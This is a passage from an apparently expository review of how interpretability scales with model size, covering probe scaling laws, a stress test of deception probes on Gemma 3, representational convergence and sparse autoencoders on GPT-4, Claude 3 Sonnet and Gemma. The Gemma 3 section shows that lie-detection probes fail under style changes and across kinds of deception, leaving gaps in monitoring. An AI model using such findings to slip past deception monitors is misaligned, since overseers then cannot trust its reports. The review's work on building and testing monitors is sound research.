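E(N) = A·N^(−α), with A = 0.15 and α = 0.22,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of the model multiplies the error by 0.86. That is steady but slow, since halving the error takes a model about 25 times larger.

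With fewer labels the error lies somewhere between 0.5, which is guessing, and this floor. The fitted law is

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N),

where D is the number of labels and B is about 3,400 for Qwen2.5. The fraction at the end is the share of the distance to the floor that the probe has still to cover. For a 7-billion-parameter model with 10,000 labels, the floor is 0.095 and the fraction is 0.11, so the predicted error is 0.095 + 0.405 × 0.11, or about 0.14. Because D appears multiplied by √N, a model four times larger needs half as many labels to get equally far. Fitted separately, the smallest model needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway to its floor and the largest only 240. The points between are ragged, and the 7B and 32B models both needed more than the trend implies.

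The label counts are relevant to the worry that wide models look readable because their probes have more weights. The CC++ probe has about 21,500 weights in the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 655,000 in the largest. More weights would normally require more labeled examples, but the number needed fell. Wu and Wei also scored every probe on held-out data. For the truth dataset, they held out whole relations, so a probe trained on, say, birthplaces and employers is tested on a kind of fact it has not seen.

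The error fell with size for all 30 combinations of task and family, though at very different rates. The figures below are for CC++ probes on Qwen2.5.

| Task: what the probe must detect | Error multiplier per doubling of size | Labels to reach an error of 0.10, 7B | Same, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General harm: a request asks for something harmful | 0.75 | 920 | 120 |
| Sycophancy: the assistant agrees with a false claim | 0.75 | 3,000 | 780 |
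| Prompt injection: a harmful request sits inside data an agent reads | 0.88 | 8,200 | 1,300 |
| Jailbreak: a harmful request sits inside text meant to defeat safeguards | 0.87 | not reached with a million | 20,000 |
| Truth: a stated fact is false | 0.86 | not reached with a million | 2,900 |
| Policy violation: some content breaks a given rule | 0.89 | 220,000 | 88,000 |

For truth, the multiplier ranges from 0.76 in Qwen3.5 to 0.93 in Ministral-3. Some of this spread is probably noise, because few families come in many sizes. When Wu and Wei fitted the law to neighbouring pairs of Qwen2.5 models, α ranged from 0.57 to slightly below zero, and it became stable only when the fit included about four sizes spanning a factor of ten. For policy violation on Gemma-4, α is 0.04, so halving the error would take a model millions of times larger.

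Wu and Wei replaced the last-token probe with a small neural network on the truth task in 13 models and found almost no benefit from the nonlinear probe. AUROC changed by −0.001 on average, with a spread of 0.011. Reading every layer, as CC++ does, helps less in larger models. With a million labels, CC++ beat the last-token probe by 0.08 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and by less than 0.005 on the two largest. In a large model, one token at one well-chosen layer therefore holds nearly all the information either probe can extract about whether a statement is true. The best layer was between 64% and 80% of the way through the network at every size.

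The truth dataset can't establish that truth is easier to read in larger models, because larger models have also learned more facts. A probe can't detect that Darnell served in the Army if the model never learned it, so the error could fall with size even if the facts a model has learned were equally easy to read at every size.

The sycophancy dataset partly separates the two. Wu and Wei kept only facts on which the smallest Qwen2.5 chat model judged both the true and the false version correctly, so the larger models should have learned them too. The error still fell, and faster than on the unfiltered facts. But only about one pair in eight passed the filter, whereas a judge answering at random would pass one in four, so some of the surviving facts may be lucky guesses. Results on general harm, which depends less on obscure facts, improved just as quickly. This is better evidence that something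 besides stored knowledge is involved, which might be a cleaner representation or a better understanding of the request.

The laws cover models up to 72 billion parameters, and other results suggest how they might extend. Qwen2.5 models trained as assistants had lower errors than the base models at every size. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, behaved like ordinary models with a parameter count between their active and total counts. Further training also reduced the last-token error on OLMo-3 7B, from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.111 in the released model.

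### A stress test on Gemma 3

All of these scores come from test examples built the same way as the training examples. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested probes on examples that differed from their training examples, using the 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B versions of Google's Gemma 3. In the main dataset, the model answers 1,000 factual questions twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to give false answers. The probe reads the last token of the answer. Kumar then told the models to answer in one of eight styles, such as a pirate's or a formal academic's, and applied the same probe.

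| AUROC | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same style as in training | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Average over eight new styles | 0.652 | 0.759 | 0.609 | 0.485 |
| Unseen styles, after training on four others | not tested | 0.979 | not tested | 0.983 |

On clean data, the probe is almost perfect at every model size. When the style changes, it does best at 4B and performs at chance at 27B. Kumar attributes this to larger models following style instructions more faithfully, which overwrites the stylistic cues the probe relied on. When the probes were also trained on four of the styles, their performance recovered on the other four, and Kumar concludes that the decline with size comes entirely from narrow training data.

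That conclusion is too strong, because the layer changed along with the training data. The 0.485 at 27B comes from layer 27 and the 0.983 from layer 34. At layer 34, the probe trained without added styles already scored 0.921 on the same four unseen styles, so most of the apparent recovery came with the change of layer, and the varied training added about 0.06. The 4B probe trained without added styles also scored differently in the two experiments, with 0.759 in one and about 0.91 in the other.

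Clean data barely helps in choosing a layer, because layers that differ enormously in robustness can all score close to 1. Kumar's own estimates of the best layer had error ranges covering most of the network. Because the comparison uses only one layer per model, the falling scores may reflect which layers happened to score slightly higher on clean data as much as they reflect model size. They do show that a near-perfect clean score is not evidence of robustness in large or small models.

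It is also unclear what the probe detects. Between 29% and 41% of the answers in the "deceptive" half were actually correct, because the model had not followed the instruction to give a false answer. The probe scored these as highly as the real falsehoods, with AUROCs between 0.998 and 1.000 for both groups at 4B and 27B. It therefore seems to detect that the model has been told to lie, whether or not it does. Kumar points out that this could still be an internal state resembling an intention to deceive, which might be worth monitoring. But it could equally be a trace of the instruction, which would be absent if a model deceived without being told to. Varied styles don't distinguish the two possibilities, because every deceptive example still begins with an instruction to lie.

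Kumar compared instructed falsehoods with two other kinds of deception: characters who lie in a role-play, and answers that contradict the model's estimated belief. Probes trained on one kind usually failed on another. At 27B, the probe trained on instructed falsehoods scored 0.460 on role-play and 0.147 on contradicted beliefs. Reversing the probe's verdicts on contradicted beliefs would give 0.853, so the direction carries information about that kind of deception but with the opposite sign. A monitor that used the probe unreversed would do worse there than random guessing.

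Kumar argues that the kinds of deception diverge as models grow. The six transfer scores average 0.53, 0.55, 0.58 and 0.42 from the smallest model to the largest, so only the 27B result supports this claim. Retraining the probes at the layer best suited to the target didn't help at 12B or 27B, so mismatched layers are unlikely to have caused the failures.

Kumar also rejects the idea that deception is a single direction, partly because a probe limited to the direction of greatest variation scored only 0.61 to 0.80, while one with five such directions scored at least 0.91. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a logistic regression on the whole activation also uses a single direction, and it scored 0.998 or more. The result means that the useful direction isn't the one along which activations vary most. The failed transfers are better evidence that no single direction works for every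 kind of deception. As in Wu and Wei's experiments, a nonlinear probe gained almost nothing over a linear one at any model size.

### Readable without being used

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, compared what a probe can decode from the Pythia models with what the models answer. Each prompt lists six entities, each with a task, then adds distracting text and asks for one entity's task. A probe tries to decode the right task from the activation at the end of the question. Random guessing among the six would be right 17% of the time. Probes on the trained models stayed around that level at 160 and 410 million parameters, and reached 65% to 71% at 1 billion and above. This looks more like a threshold than a power law, because probes did no better on the 6.9B model than on the 1B model.

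In the fully trained 1.4B model, the probe found the right task on 225 of the 272 trials that the model got wrong. The output scores may still have contained the right answer on those trials, so the result doesn't show that the model lost it on the way to the output. For example, a model choosing between answers 0 and 1 could always give answer 0 a score of 0, and give answer 1 a score of −1 when answer 1 is right and −2 when it is wrong. The model would always pick 0, but the right answer could still be worked out from the two scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha trained decoders on the final activation and on the output scores, and detected no advantage for the activation on the fully trained model's errors.

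Intervening on the activations gives stronger evidence. In the 1.4B model, pushing the activation away from the model's answer and towards the probe's corrected 174 of 271 errors, while a random push of the same size corrected 21. Moving the activation along the probe's direction can therefore change the output, though the unaltered model may not rely on that direction.

Their comparison of geometry across model sizes gave less consistent results. They probed the activations after keeping only the directions that most affect the score of the correct answer, and again after keeping only those that best separate the average activations for the different tasks. In the 1B and 1.4B models, probes using the first set of directions got worse relative to probes using the second as training progressed. At 6.9B, the estimated trend was in the opposite direction but wasn't significant. A geometric pattern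 found in a small model may therefore not hold in a larger one.

*Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2026) trains networks on sequences of the letters A, B and C, emitted by a machine with three hidden states. Because the source is known, the correct representation can be worked out exactly, which nobody can do for natural language. The ideal predictor keeps a running estimate of how likely each state is, say 70%, 20% and 10%. A linear probe can recover this estimate from the network's last layer, and the distance between the probe's output and the exact probabilities measures how well the network represents them.

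In 16 small transformers of about 142,000 parameters, the probe's error fell roughly as a power law over 10 million training steps, alongside the prediction error. The networks stayed the same size, so scale here means the amount of training. In one run of 100 million steps, however, the probe's error eventually rose again and began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that a finite network can't represent the ideal estimate exactly, and that it passes close to the ideal before settling on a nearby substitute. If so, a human-defined concept can become easier to read for most of training and then slightly harder as the network moves towards its own version of the concept.

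### Whether large models converge

If all large models ended up with the same representation, interpretability work on one would carry over to the rest. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks come to share one statistical model of reality as they scale, even when trained on different kinds of data. Much of the evidence comes from comparing nearest neighbours. A vision model processes a set of photographs, a language model processes their captions, and the researchers list each item's ten nearest neighbours in both models. The overlap between the lists measures how similar the two representations are, and it grows with model size.

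Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that similarity scores can rise even when models' representations don't become more alike. Studies often report the best match over all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models offer 144 pairs and two 80-layer models offer 6,400, so the deeper models have more chances of a high score by luck. To correct for this, they shuffle which caption goes with which picture, recompute the score, and count only the excess over the shuffled result. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the trend with size then largely disappeared for measures that compare the whole arrangement of items, but survived for measures that compare nearest neighbours. This means larger models increasingly place the same items near each other, but not at the same distances.

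The global half of that finding is disputed. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that correcting a maximum taken over layers can itself remove a trend, so whether the whole arrangement converges remains open. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence between models overwhelming but finds no consensus on what they are converging to.

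For interpretability, what models converge to matters more than whether they converge. Two models may agree because they learned from similar data by similar methods, even if they use no concept that people have. Suppose two large models both group molecules by a regularity that no chemist has noticed. Their neighbour lists would match perfectly, but a chemist would understand neither, because the lists show which molecules are close but not why.

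*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related philosophical concern that, without an independent way to determine what a representation is about, alignment may reflect shared accidental correlations rather than shared content. Some evidence for convergence comes from comparisons with the human brain, but matching patterns of brain activity is not the same as matching concepts that a person can state. A more direct test would be to ask people which items belong together and why, then check whether larger models' groupings fit their answers better.

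## Sparse autoencoders on the GPT-4 family and Claude 3 Sonnet

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to list everything a layer represents, including concepts that no researcher thought to probe for. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic published work applying SAEs to their commercial models GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, respectively. Until then, most SAEs had been small and trained on small models.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

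Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs on GPT-2 small and on a series of increasingly large models that share GPT-4's design, ending with GPT-4 itself. They ran text through the subject model, saved the residual stream at one layer for each token, and scaled every activation to length 1. Training then repeats four steps on each activation x:

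1. The encoder, a matrix with one row per latent, gives each of the n latents a score. The score is the dot product of the latent's row with x − b, where b is a learned central point.
2. The TopK rule keeps the k highest scores and sets all the others to zero.
3. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by that latent's direction and adds the results to b, which gives the reconstruction x̂.
4. The training procedure adjusts both matrices to reduce the loss, ‖x − x̂‖², which is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction.

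In symbols, z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)) and x̂ = W_dec·z + b.

Many earlier SAEs used a penalty instead of TopK to keep the number of active latents low. They set negative scores to zero and added λ times the sum of the scores to the loss. This penalty makes the SAE underestimate how strongly each feature is present. If a single latent accounts for an activation of strength a, a score of z gives a loss of (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest when z is a − λ/2 rather than a. TopK removes this bias. It also lets researchers set k directly, so they can compare dictionaries of different widths at the same sparsity.

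Large dictionaries also tend to contain dead latents. A latent that never reaches the top k contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so training doesn't change it and it stays useless. Gao and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it had not been active for 10 million tokens, and up to 90% of latents died in tests without countermeasures. To reduce this, they initialized each latent's encoder row to point the same way as its decoder direction. They also added a second loss that trains a group of dead latents to reconstruct x − x̂, the error left by the live latents. In their largest SAE, with 16 million latents, only 7% were dead.

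### OpenAI's scaling law

For GPT-4, the fitted law for the reconstruction error, as a share of the variance, is

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

The first term shrinks as the dictionary widens. The second is the irreducible loss, which doesn't depend on n. With k = 32 the law simplifies to

L(n, 32) ≈ 1.49 · n^(−0.163) + 0.20.

With 131,072 latents, the first term is 0.22 and the total error is 0.42. With 16.8 million, the first term is 0.10 and the total is 0.30, so a dictionary 128 times wider removes less than a third of the error. A billion latents would reduce the error to about 0.25, and no dictionary could reduce it below 0.20 at this sparsity. Raising k to 128 lowers that floor only to 0.18.

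The 0.30 is a prediction. OpenAI lacked the compute to train its 16-million-latent SAE until it stopped improving, so the series of fully trained SAEs doesn't include it. The floor is also an extrapolation, and it surprised the researchers, because a wide enough dictionary could in principle rebuild any activation. They suspect that part of each activation has too little structure for an SAE to capture. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) points out that OpenAI fitted the law at a single layer, which leaves open how the constants vary from layer to layer.

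Letting more latents be active at once (a larger k) can lower reconstruction error as much as making the dictionary many times wider. By the same law, quadrupling k from 32 to 128 with 131,072 latents lowers the error from 0.42 to 0.34, which would take a dictionary about 19 times wider at k = 32. But on GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that latents were harder to describe with simple patterns of words when k was larger. The law also fails as k approaches the width of the layer, because reconstruction then becomes easy without any sparse features. In GPT-2 small, whose width is 768, the trends began to break down at around k = 256, and by k = 512 many latents were active on a large share of tokens and were noticeably less interpretable.

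### Larger subject models

OpenAI also compared subject models of different sizes, with k fixed at 32. Larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error, and the exponent was worse, so each doubling of the dictionary removed a smaller share of the error. Suppose the exponent is 0.20 for a small model and 0.15 for a large one. Halving the reducible error then takes a dictionary 32 times wider for the small model and about 100 times wider for the large one, and the gap grows as the target error gets lower.

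More recent results on open models are consistent with this. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, trained SAEs with about 32,000 latents on a layer near the middle of each of three Qwen3 models. The SAEs left 20% of the variance unexplained in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 26% in the 8-billion-parameter one. The study was about training data, so this is not a controlled test of model size. In its main experiments, on Llama-3.1 8B, an SAE with about 128,000 latents had an error only 4 percentage points lower than one with about 32,000. If Qwen3 behaves roughly the same way, an SAE four times wider would not make up for a model nearly five times larger.

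In both comparisons, k stayed the same as the subject model grew, which puts the larger model at a disadvantage if more of its features are active on each token. On GPT-4, quadrupling k had the same effect as a 19-fold increase in width, so raising k modestly with model size might remove much of the decline in coverage. The evidence shows that coverage gets worse as models grow when k is fixed, but not how much of the decline comes from fixing k.

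OpenAI's comparison is also limited to one layer, five-sixths of the way through each network. OpenAI didn't disclose the sizes of the models, so outsiders can't calculate how quickly the required dictionary grows with the number of parameters. All the text came in passages of 64 tokens. The researchers found that later tokens are harder to reconstruct, perhaps because the model has more information to represent, so the errors would probably be higher on long documents.

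### GPT-4 with a reconstructed layer

The part missing from the reconstruction, an error of 30%, affects the model's behaviour. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's residual stream at the chosen layer with the 16-million-latent SAE's reconstruction and ran the rest of the network from there. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

The measure that earlier studies used makes the same SAE look much better. It compares the reconstruction with setting the residual stream to zero:

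fidelity = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_normal),

where each L is GPT-4's prediction loss under that condition. The SAE scores 98.2%, but zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Suppose, for illustration, that the loss is 2 normally, 12 with the stream set to zero and 2.18 with the SAE. Fidelity is 98.2%, yet language models improve so slowly with compute that an extra 0.18 of loss could undo a tenfold increase in training.

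The 10% figure means that the SAE's reconstruction errors raise GPT-4's loss about as much as cutting its training compute by 90% would. It does not measure the share of GPT-4's features that the SAE found. On this measure, interpretation should get harder with scale even if the SAE's errors always raise the loss by the same amount. Loss falls more slowly as compute grows, so the same increase in loss is equivalent to losing a larger share of a stronger model's training compute. SAEs would have to become more accurate to hold the figure at 10%.

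### What the latents of Claude 3 Sonnet respond to

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They used the older method with a sparsity penalty, and many latents in the wider SAEs died.

| Dictionary width | Dead latents | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
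| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

Each of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance, with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token. That is close to the 70% predicted for GPT-4, but Anthropic's SAEs used many more latents per token and were trained on a different layer, so the figures do not show which model's activations are easier to reconstruct.

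The latents were much easier to understand than neurons. Anthropic's larger Claude 3 Opus predicted the activations of 100 random latents significantly better than those of 100 random neurons, using a method like the one OpenAI used on GPT-2 XL. The SAE also did more than rediscover the clearest neurons. For 82% of the latents sampled from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation with the latent above 0.3. Low neuron scores, like those Bills and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL, therefore don't imply that a model's features are unreadable.

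Some latents stand for abstract concepts. One responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Chinese, Russian and Greek, and to photographs of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. Another responds to errors in computer code. It is active on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages and on division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. Sonnet predicted an error message when the researchers forced this latent to a high value on correct code, and predicted the output faulty code would have given without the mistake when they forced it to a strongly negative value.

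A third latent responds to functions that add numbers, including those that add only by calling another function. The researchers activated it artificially while Sonnet read a function that multiplies its inputs, and asked for the function's result with inputs 1 and 2. Sonnet answered 3 and explained that the function returns a sum, as the latent's description predicts.

In Anthropic's earlier work on a one-layer transformer, typical latents predicted things like biology nouns after the word "the". The contrast with Sonnet fits the rising part of Olah's curve, where stronger models have crisper concepts. But the researchers chose the examples above because they were striking and easy to interpret, and even these latents are less specific when weakly active. The Golden Gate Bridge latent, for instance, responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks.

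Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had the impression that most latents in GPT-2 small were interpretable, even on randomly chosen activations. GPT-4 had more complex latents, such as one for algebraic rings, but a large fraction of the random activations did not fit a single meaning. The researchers thought better methods and larger SAEs might fix this. The comparison is informal, and the GPT-4 SAE may have been further from complete. Still, the comparison suggests that the most impressive latents can improve with model size while the typical latent becomes harder to interpret.

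Automated scoring can hide this problem. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that is active only at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The explanation "the word stop" scores highly because it covers every case where the latent is active, even though it also covers many where the latent is inactive. They warn that this failure gets worse as SAEs grow and their latents become more specific.

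It can also be hard to find the latents that matter for a particular answer. Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They switched off each active latent in turn and measured the effect on the answer, "Sacramento". The five with the largest effects responded to Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers, which is a sensible set of intermediate steps. The California latent ranked only 97th by strength of activation, and someone who read only the ten most active latents would have found just three of the ten most influential. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and for some other prompts they found no interesting intermediate steps.

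### When concepts appear in Pythia

GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet are single large models, so their latents can't show at what size a concept first appears. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) studied ten Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They ran about 26,000 exam questions through each model and saved the activation at the last token. For the largest model, they used an SAE with only 512 latents, one of which was active per question. A language model labelled the latents with phrases such as "Newton's Laws Applications". To apply the same SAE to a smaller model, they first rotated that model's activations to match the largest model's as closely as possible.

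Models with up to 160 million parameters activated fewer than 5% of the labelled concepts, while the 410-million-parameter model activated about 95%. Most subjects followed this pattern, but in business the smallest models activated a few concepts, and only models with more than a billion parameters covered the subject reliably. The researchers conclude that a model needs a certain capacity to store such concepts.

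A simpler explanation is that the smaller models arrange their concepts differently. The SAE was trained on the largest model, so a small model that represents physics in its own way would appear not to represent it at all, unless a rotation happened to align the two models' representations. Gurnee and colleagues had already found a neuron that clearly responds to French in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, although a language is a simpler concept than an academic subject.

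The study's results across training raise the same doubt. When the researchers applied the final model's SAE to earlier versions of the 12-billion-parameter model, the share of active concepts rose from under 3% in the first thousand steps to over 99% at the end, but fell by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000. The model is unlikely to have lost a third of its concepts, and the researchers suggest it may have been reorganising them.

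The labels are also broad (one is "Natural Phenomena and Processes"), and each had to pass a test on only ten examples. The jump at 410 million parameters is therefore better evidence that larger Pythia models resemble the largest one than that they have new concepts.

### Missing concepts and the cost of finding them

Claude 3 Sonnet can name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. To see why, they took between 100 and 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and compared how often each word occurs in text with whether the dictionaries had a latent for it. A dictionary had about an even chance of having a latent for a concept whose frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, or roughly once in 12 million tokens for a dictionary with 12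 million live latents. If the pattern continues, finding a latent for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live latents.

A model can represent a concept even if the dictionary has no latent for it. If one latent stands for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State, the two together can identify New York City. A linear probe trained on examples of a borough that has no latent might also detect it. Missing latents are therefore mainly a problem for coverage, and they matter less to someone who already knows which concept to look for. But if larger models represent more rare concepts, a dictionary with a latent for each of them has to grow in proportion to how rare they are.

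Training an SAE takes compute proportional to the number of latents times the number of training tokens. Templeton and colleagues point out that if each concept must appear a fixed number of times in training, the number of tokens must grow in proportion to the number of latents. Compute then grows with the square of the number of latents, so reaching concepts ten times rarer takes a hundred times as much.

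Gao and colleagues measured a slightly gentler trend on GPT-4. The number of tokens an SAE needed to finish training grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents, so compute grew as n^1.65. At that rate, increasing the number of latents from 131,072 to 16.8 million takes about 3,000 times as much compute and lowers the error from 0.42 to 0.30. They expect the trend to steepen eventually, because otherwise each latent would have almost no training examples.

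OpenAI skipped the latents that TopK sets to zero, which can cut training compute by up to a factor of six. The reduction can't be larger because the encoder still has to score every latent to find the top k. Even with this saving, OpenAI had to split the 16-million-latent SAE into 512 parts, and trained it on 40 billion tokens.

SAE training can reuse some of its data. Koriagin and colleagues trained SAEs on Llama-3.1 8B, keeping the total amount of training fixed while varying how many different activations were used and repeated. Reconstruction improved quickly as the number of different activations grew, then levelled off at 20 million for an SAE with about 16,000 latents and 160 million for one with about 128,000. Both come to roughly 1,200 per latent, which supports Templeton and colleagues' assumption that data must grow in proportion to the number of latents.

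Reuse saves a lot of storage. At 8 kilobytes per activation, a full run of 1.28 billion tokens fills 9.5 terabytes, while the activations for the smaller SAE fill about 150 gigabytes. But reuse doesn't reduce the number of training steps or remove the limit on reconstruction. The fitted law for Llama has a ceiling of 76% of the variance at k = 32, close to the 80% that OpenAI's law implies for GPT-4.

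Nobody knows how large a complete dictionary would be. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all of Sonnet's features. They estimated that finding them all in every layer with their methods would take much more compute than training Sonnet took, and concluded that the field needs far more efficient algorithms.

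## What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained in Gemma models

The SAEs for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet left roughly a third of each activation's variance unexplained. A wider dictionary will eventually capture that remainder if it consists of features that have no latent yet, but widening may never help if it is something else. Outsiders can't check this on private models, but Google DeepMind publishes the parameters of its Gemma models. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released SAEs for every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 (2B and 9B below), with dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million latents. Training the full set took more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3, a model about 20 times the size of the 9B.

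Each latent in these SAEs has its own threshold, and any score below that threshold is set to zero. The number of active latents therefore varies from token to token, so the sparsity, L0, is the average number of active latents per token.

### Splitting the error

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studies the error vector e = x − x̂, the difference between an activation x and its reconstruction x̂. The researchers collected about 247,000 activations, used 150,000 of them to fit a matrix B so that Bx is as close as possible to e, and tested it on the rest. The part of the error that Bx predicts is the linear error, and the remainder is the nonlinear error.

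A linear map from the activation x should predict the SAE's error well where the dictionary lacks a latent. Suppose the model represents "this text is in French" along a direction f, at right angles to its other features, and no latent matches f. The error contains f multiplied by the feature's strength, and the dot product of x with f recovers that strength. Errors from existing latents are harder to predict. If the SAE has a French latent with a threshold of 0.5, no linear map can reproduce the error, which is 0.4 when French has strength 0.4 but almost zero when it has strength 2.

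About half of the error vector was linearly predictable, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% across SAEs and was smaller for wider dictionaries. Wider dictionaries also had less total error. In the middle layers of both models, these two trends cancelled out, so at a fixed sparsity the nonlinear error stayed at roughly the same share of the activation's variance at every dictionary width. In the other layers tested, the nonlinear error fell somewhat with width, but those layers have fewer SAEs to compare. Allowing more active latents reduced the nonlinear error in all the layers tested.

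To separate out the absent features, Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the total error and extended it to infinitely wide dictionaries. For illustration, suppose an SAE leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, half of it linear error. A much wider SAE leaves 24%, of which 15 points are still nonlinear, so the linear part has shrunk from 15 points to 9. If the fitted curve levels off at 20%, the first SAE's error consists of:

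- 10 points of absent features, which a wide enough dictionary would capture
- 5 points of linearly predictable error that widening would not remove
- 15 points of nonlinear error.

Separating linear from nonlinear error relies on a measurement, but dividing the linear error into absent features and the rest depends on the extrapolation.

Wider SAEs also did badly on the same tokens as narrow ones. Multiplying a narrow SAE's error on each token by a constant gave a good prediction of a wider SAE's error on that token. A wider SAE is therefore unlikely to help much when a researcher needs to understand a passage that a narrow one reconstructs badly.

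### What the nonlinear error contains

If the nonlinear error were a collection of missing features, its squared length should be easy to predict with a linear probe. Suppose the error is a sum of features, e = Σ wᵢyᵢ, where the yᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors and each strength wᵢ is either 0 or a fixed value sᵢ. Its squared length is Σ wᵢ². Because wᵢ² equals sᵢwᵢ, this is also the dot product of e with the fixed vector a = Σ sᵢyᵢ. A linear probe can compute this from the whole activation if the activation's other features are perpendicular to a. Real features overlap slightly and vary in strength, so the prediction is only approximate. Across 329 SAEs, probes predicted the squared length of whole activations almost perfectly, and that of the linear error much better than that of the nonlinear error.

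Engels and colleagues also trained a new SAE on each kind of error from one layer of the 9B model, in a case where the two errors were about equal in size. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of that error's variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on linear error. Its latents also scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated measure of interpretability. These modest differences suggest that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features than the linear error, though it may still contain some.

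The nonlinear error still affects what the model does, so an interpreter who ignored it would miss part of the computation. The researchers added each kind of error back to the reconstruction separately and ran the rest of the network. Each kind restored the model's predictions about as much as expected from its size.

The source of the nonlinear error is less clear. Engels and colleagues suspect that the SAE introduces most of it by getting the strengths or directions of known features slightly wrong. They tested their method on an SAE's own reconstructions, treating them as if they were real activations. Noise added to the SAE's output showed up mostly as nonlinear error, as they expected, while noise added to its input showed up mostly as linear error that widening the SAE would not remove. But the method failed on artificial activations built from random directions, so it depends on structure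 that nobody has fully described.

Using a better procedure to choose the active latents and their strengths, with the same dictionary, reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear error, so badly chosen strengths are unlikely to be its main cause. The dictionary's directions could be slightly wrong, or the activations might not be sums of a few fixed directions.

### Approximating a curve with straight segments

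*The Geometric Wall* develops the second possibility by treating a layer's activations as lying on a curved surface. An SAE has to approximate this surface with flat pieces, because each set of active latents can only produce points in a flat region.

The simplest case is a circle of radius 1 approximated by straight segments with their ends on the circle. The largest gap between a segment and the circle is 0.076 with 8 segments and 0.019 with 16. In general, a segment of length L leaves a gap of about κL²/8, where κ is the curvature, so halving the length quarters the gap.

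On a circle, halving the length takes twice as many segments. On a surface with d independent directions of movement, halving the width of every patch takes 2^d times as many. With n patches the gap is therefore roughly proportional to

κ · n^(−2/d).

Curvature determines how large the gap is, and the number of directions, called the intrinsic dimension, determines how quickly adding patches shrinks it. An activation in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 entries, but the estimated intrinsic dimension was only about 15 to 26 at the layers of the two models where the researchers had the most SAEs. Even with an intrinsic dimension of 20, reducing the gap to a quarter of its size would take about a million times as many patches.

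An SAE can do better than this by combining latents to follow the surface's curve. For a surface of intrinsic dimension d, that takes about d + d(d+1)/2 active latents, enough to cover every direction in which the surface extends or curves away. For dimensions of 15 to 26, that is 135 to 377 latents, far more than the 50 or so active in the SAEs that both studies mostly compare. This may partly explain why allowing more active latents lowers the error so effectively.

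To test the idea, the researchers used 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering all 68 layers of the two models. They estimated intrinsic dimension from the distances between each activation and its two nearest neighbours. To measure curvature, they fitted one flat patch to each activation's 30 nearest neighbours and another to its 200 nearest, then calculated how much more of the variance the larger patch left unexplained. They also fitted a version of Gao and colleagues' scaling law at each layer and compared these two measurements with the law's width exponent, which describes how fast the error falls as the dictionary widens.

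Error fell more slowly with width at the more curved layers. Curvature alone accounted for 98% of the variation between layers in the exponent of this decline in the 2B model, and 93% in the 9B model. Curvature and the exponent both change smoothly through a network, so some of this agreement could reflect depth. The researchers therefore held out blocks of neighbouring layers and predicted their exponents. Curvature and intrinsic dimension together predicted 83% of the variation in the 2B model and 96% in the 9B. The best formula based only on depth did worse than guessing the average in the 2B model and predicted 18% of the variation in the 9B.

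The evidence for an error floor is weaker. Most layers have SAEs of only two widths, too few to tell whether the error is declining slowly or levelling off. The researchers could fit a floor at three layers in each model, and it was higher where curvature and intrinsic dimension were higher, but three layers would fall into that order by chance one time in six.

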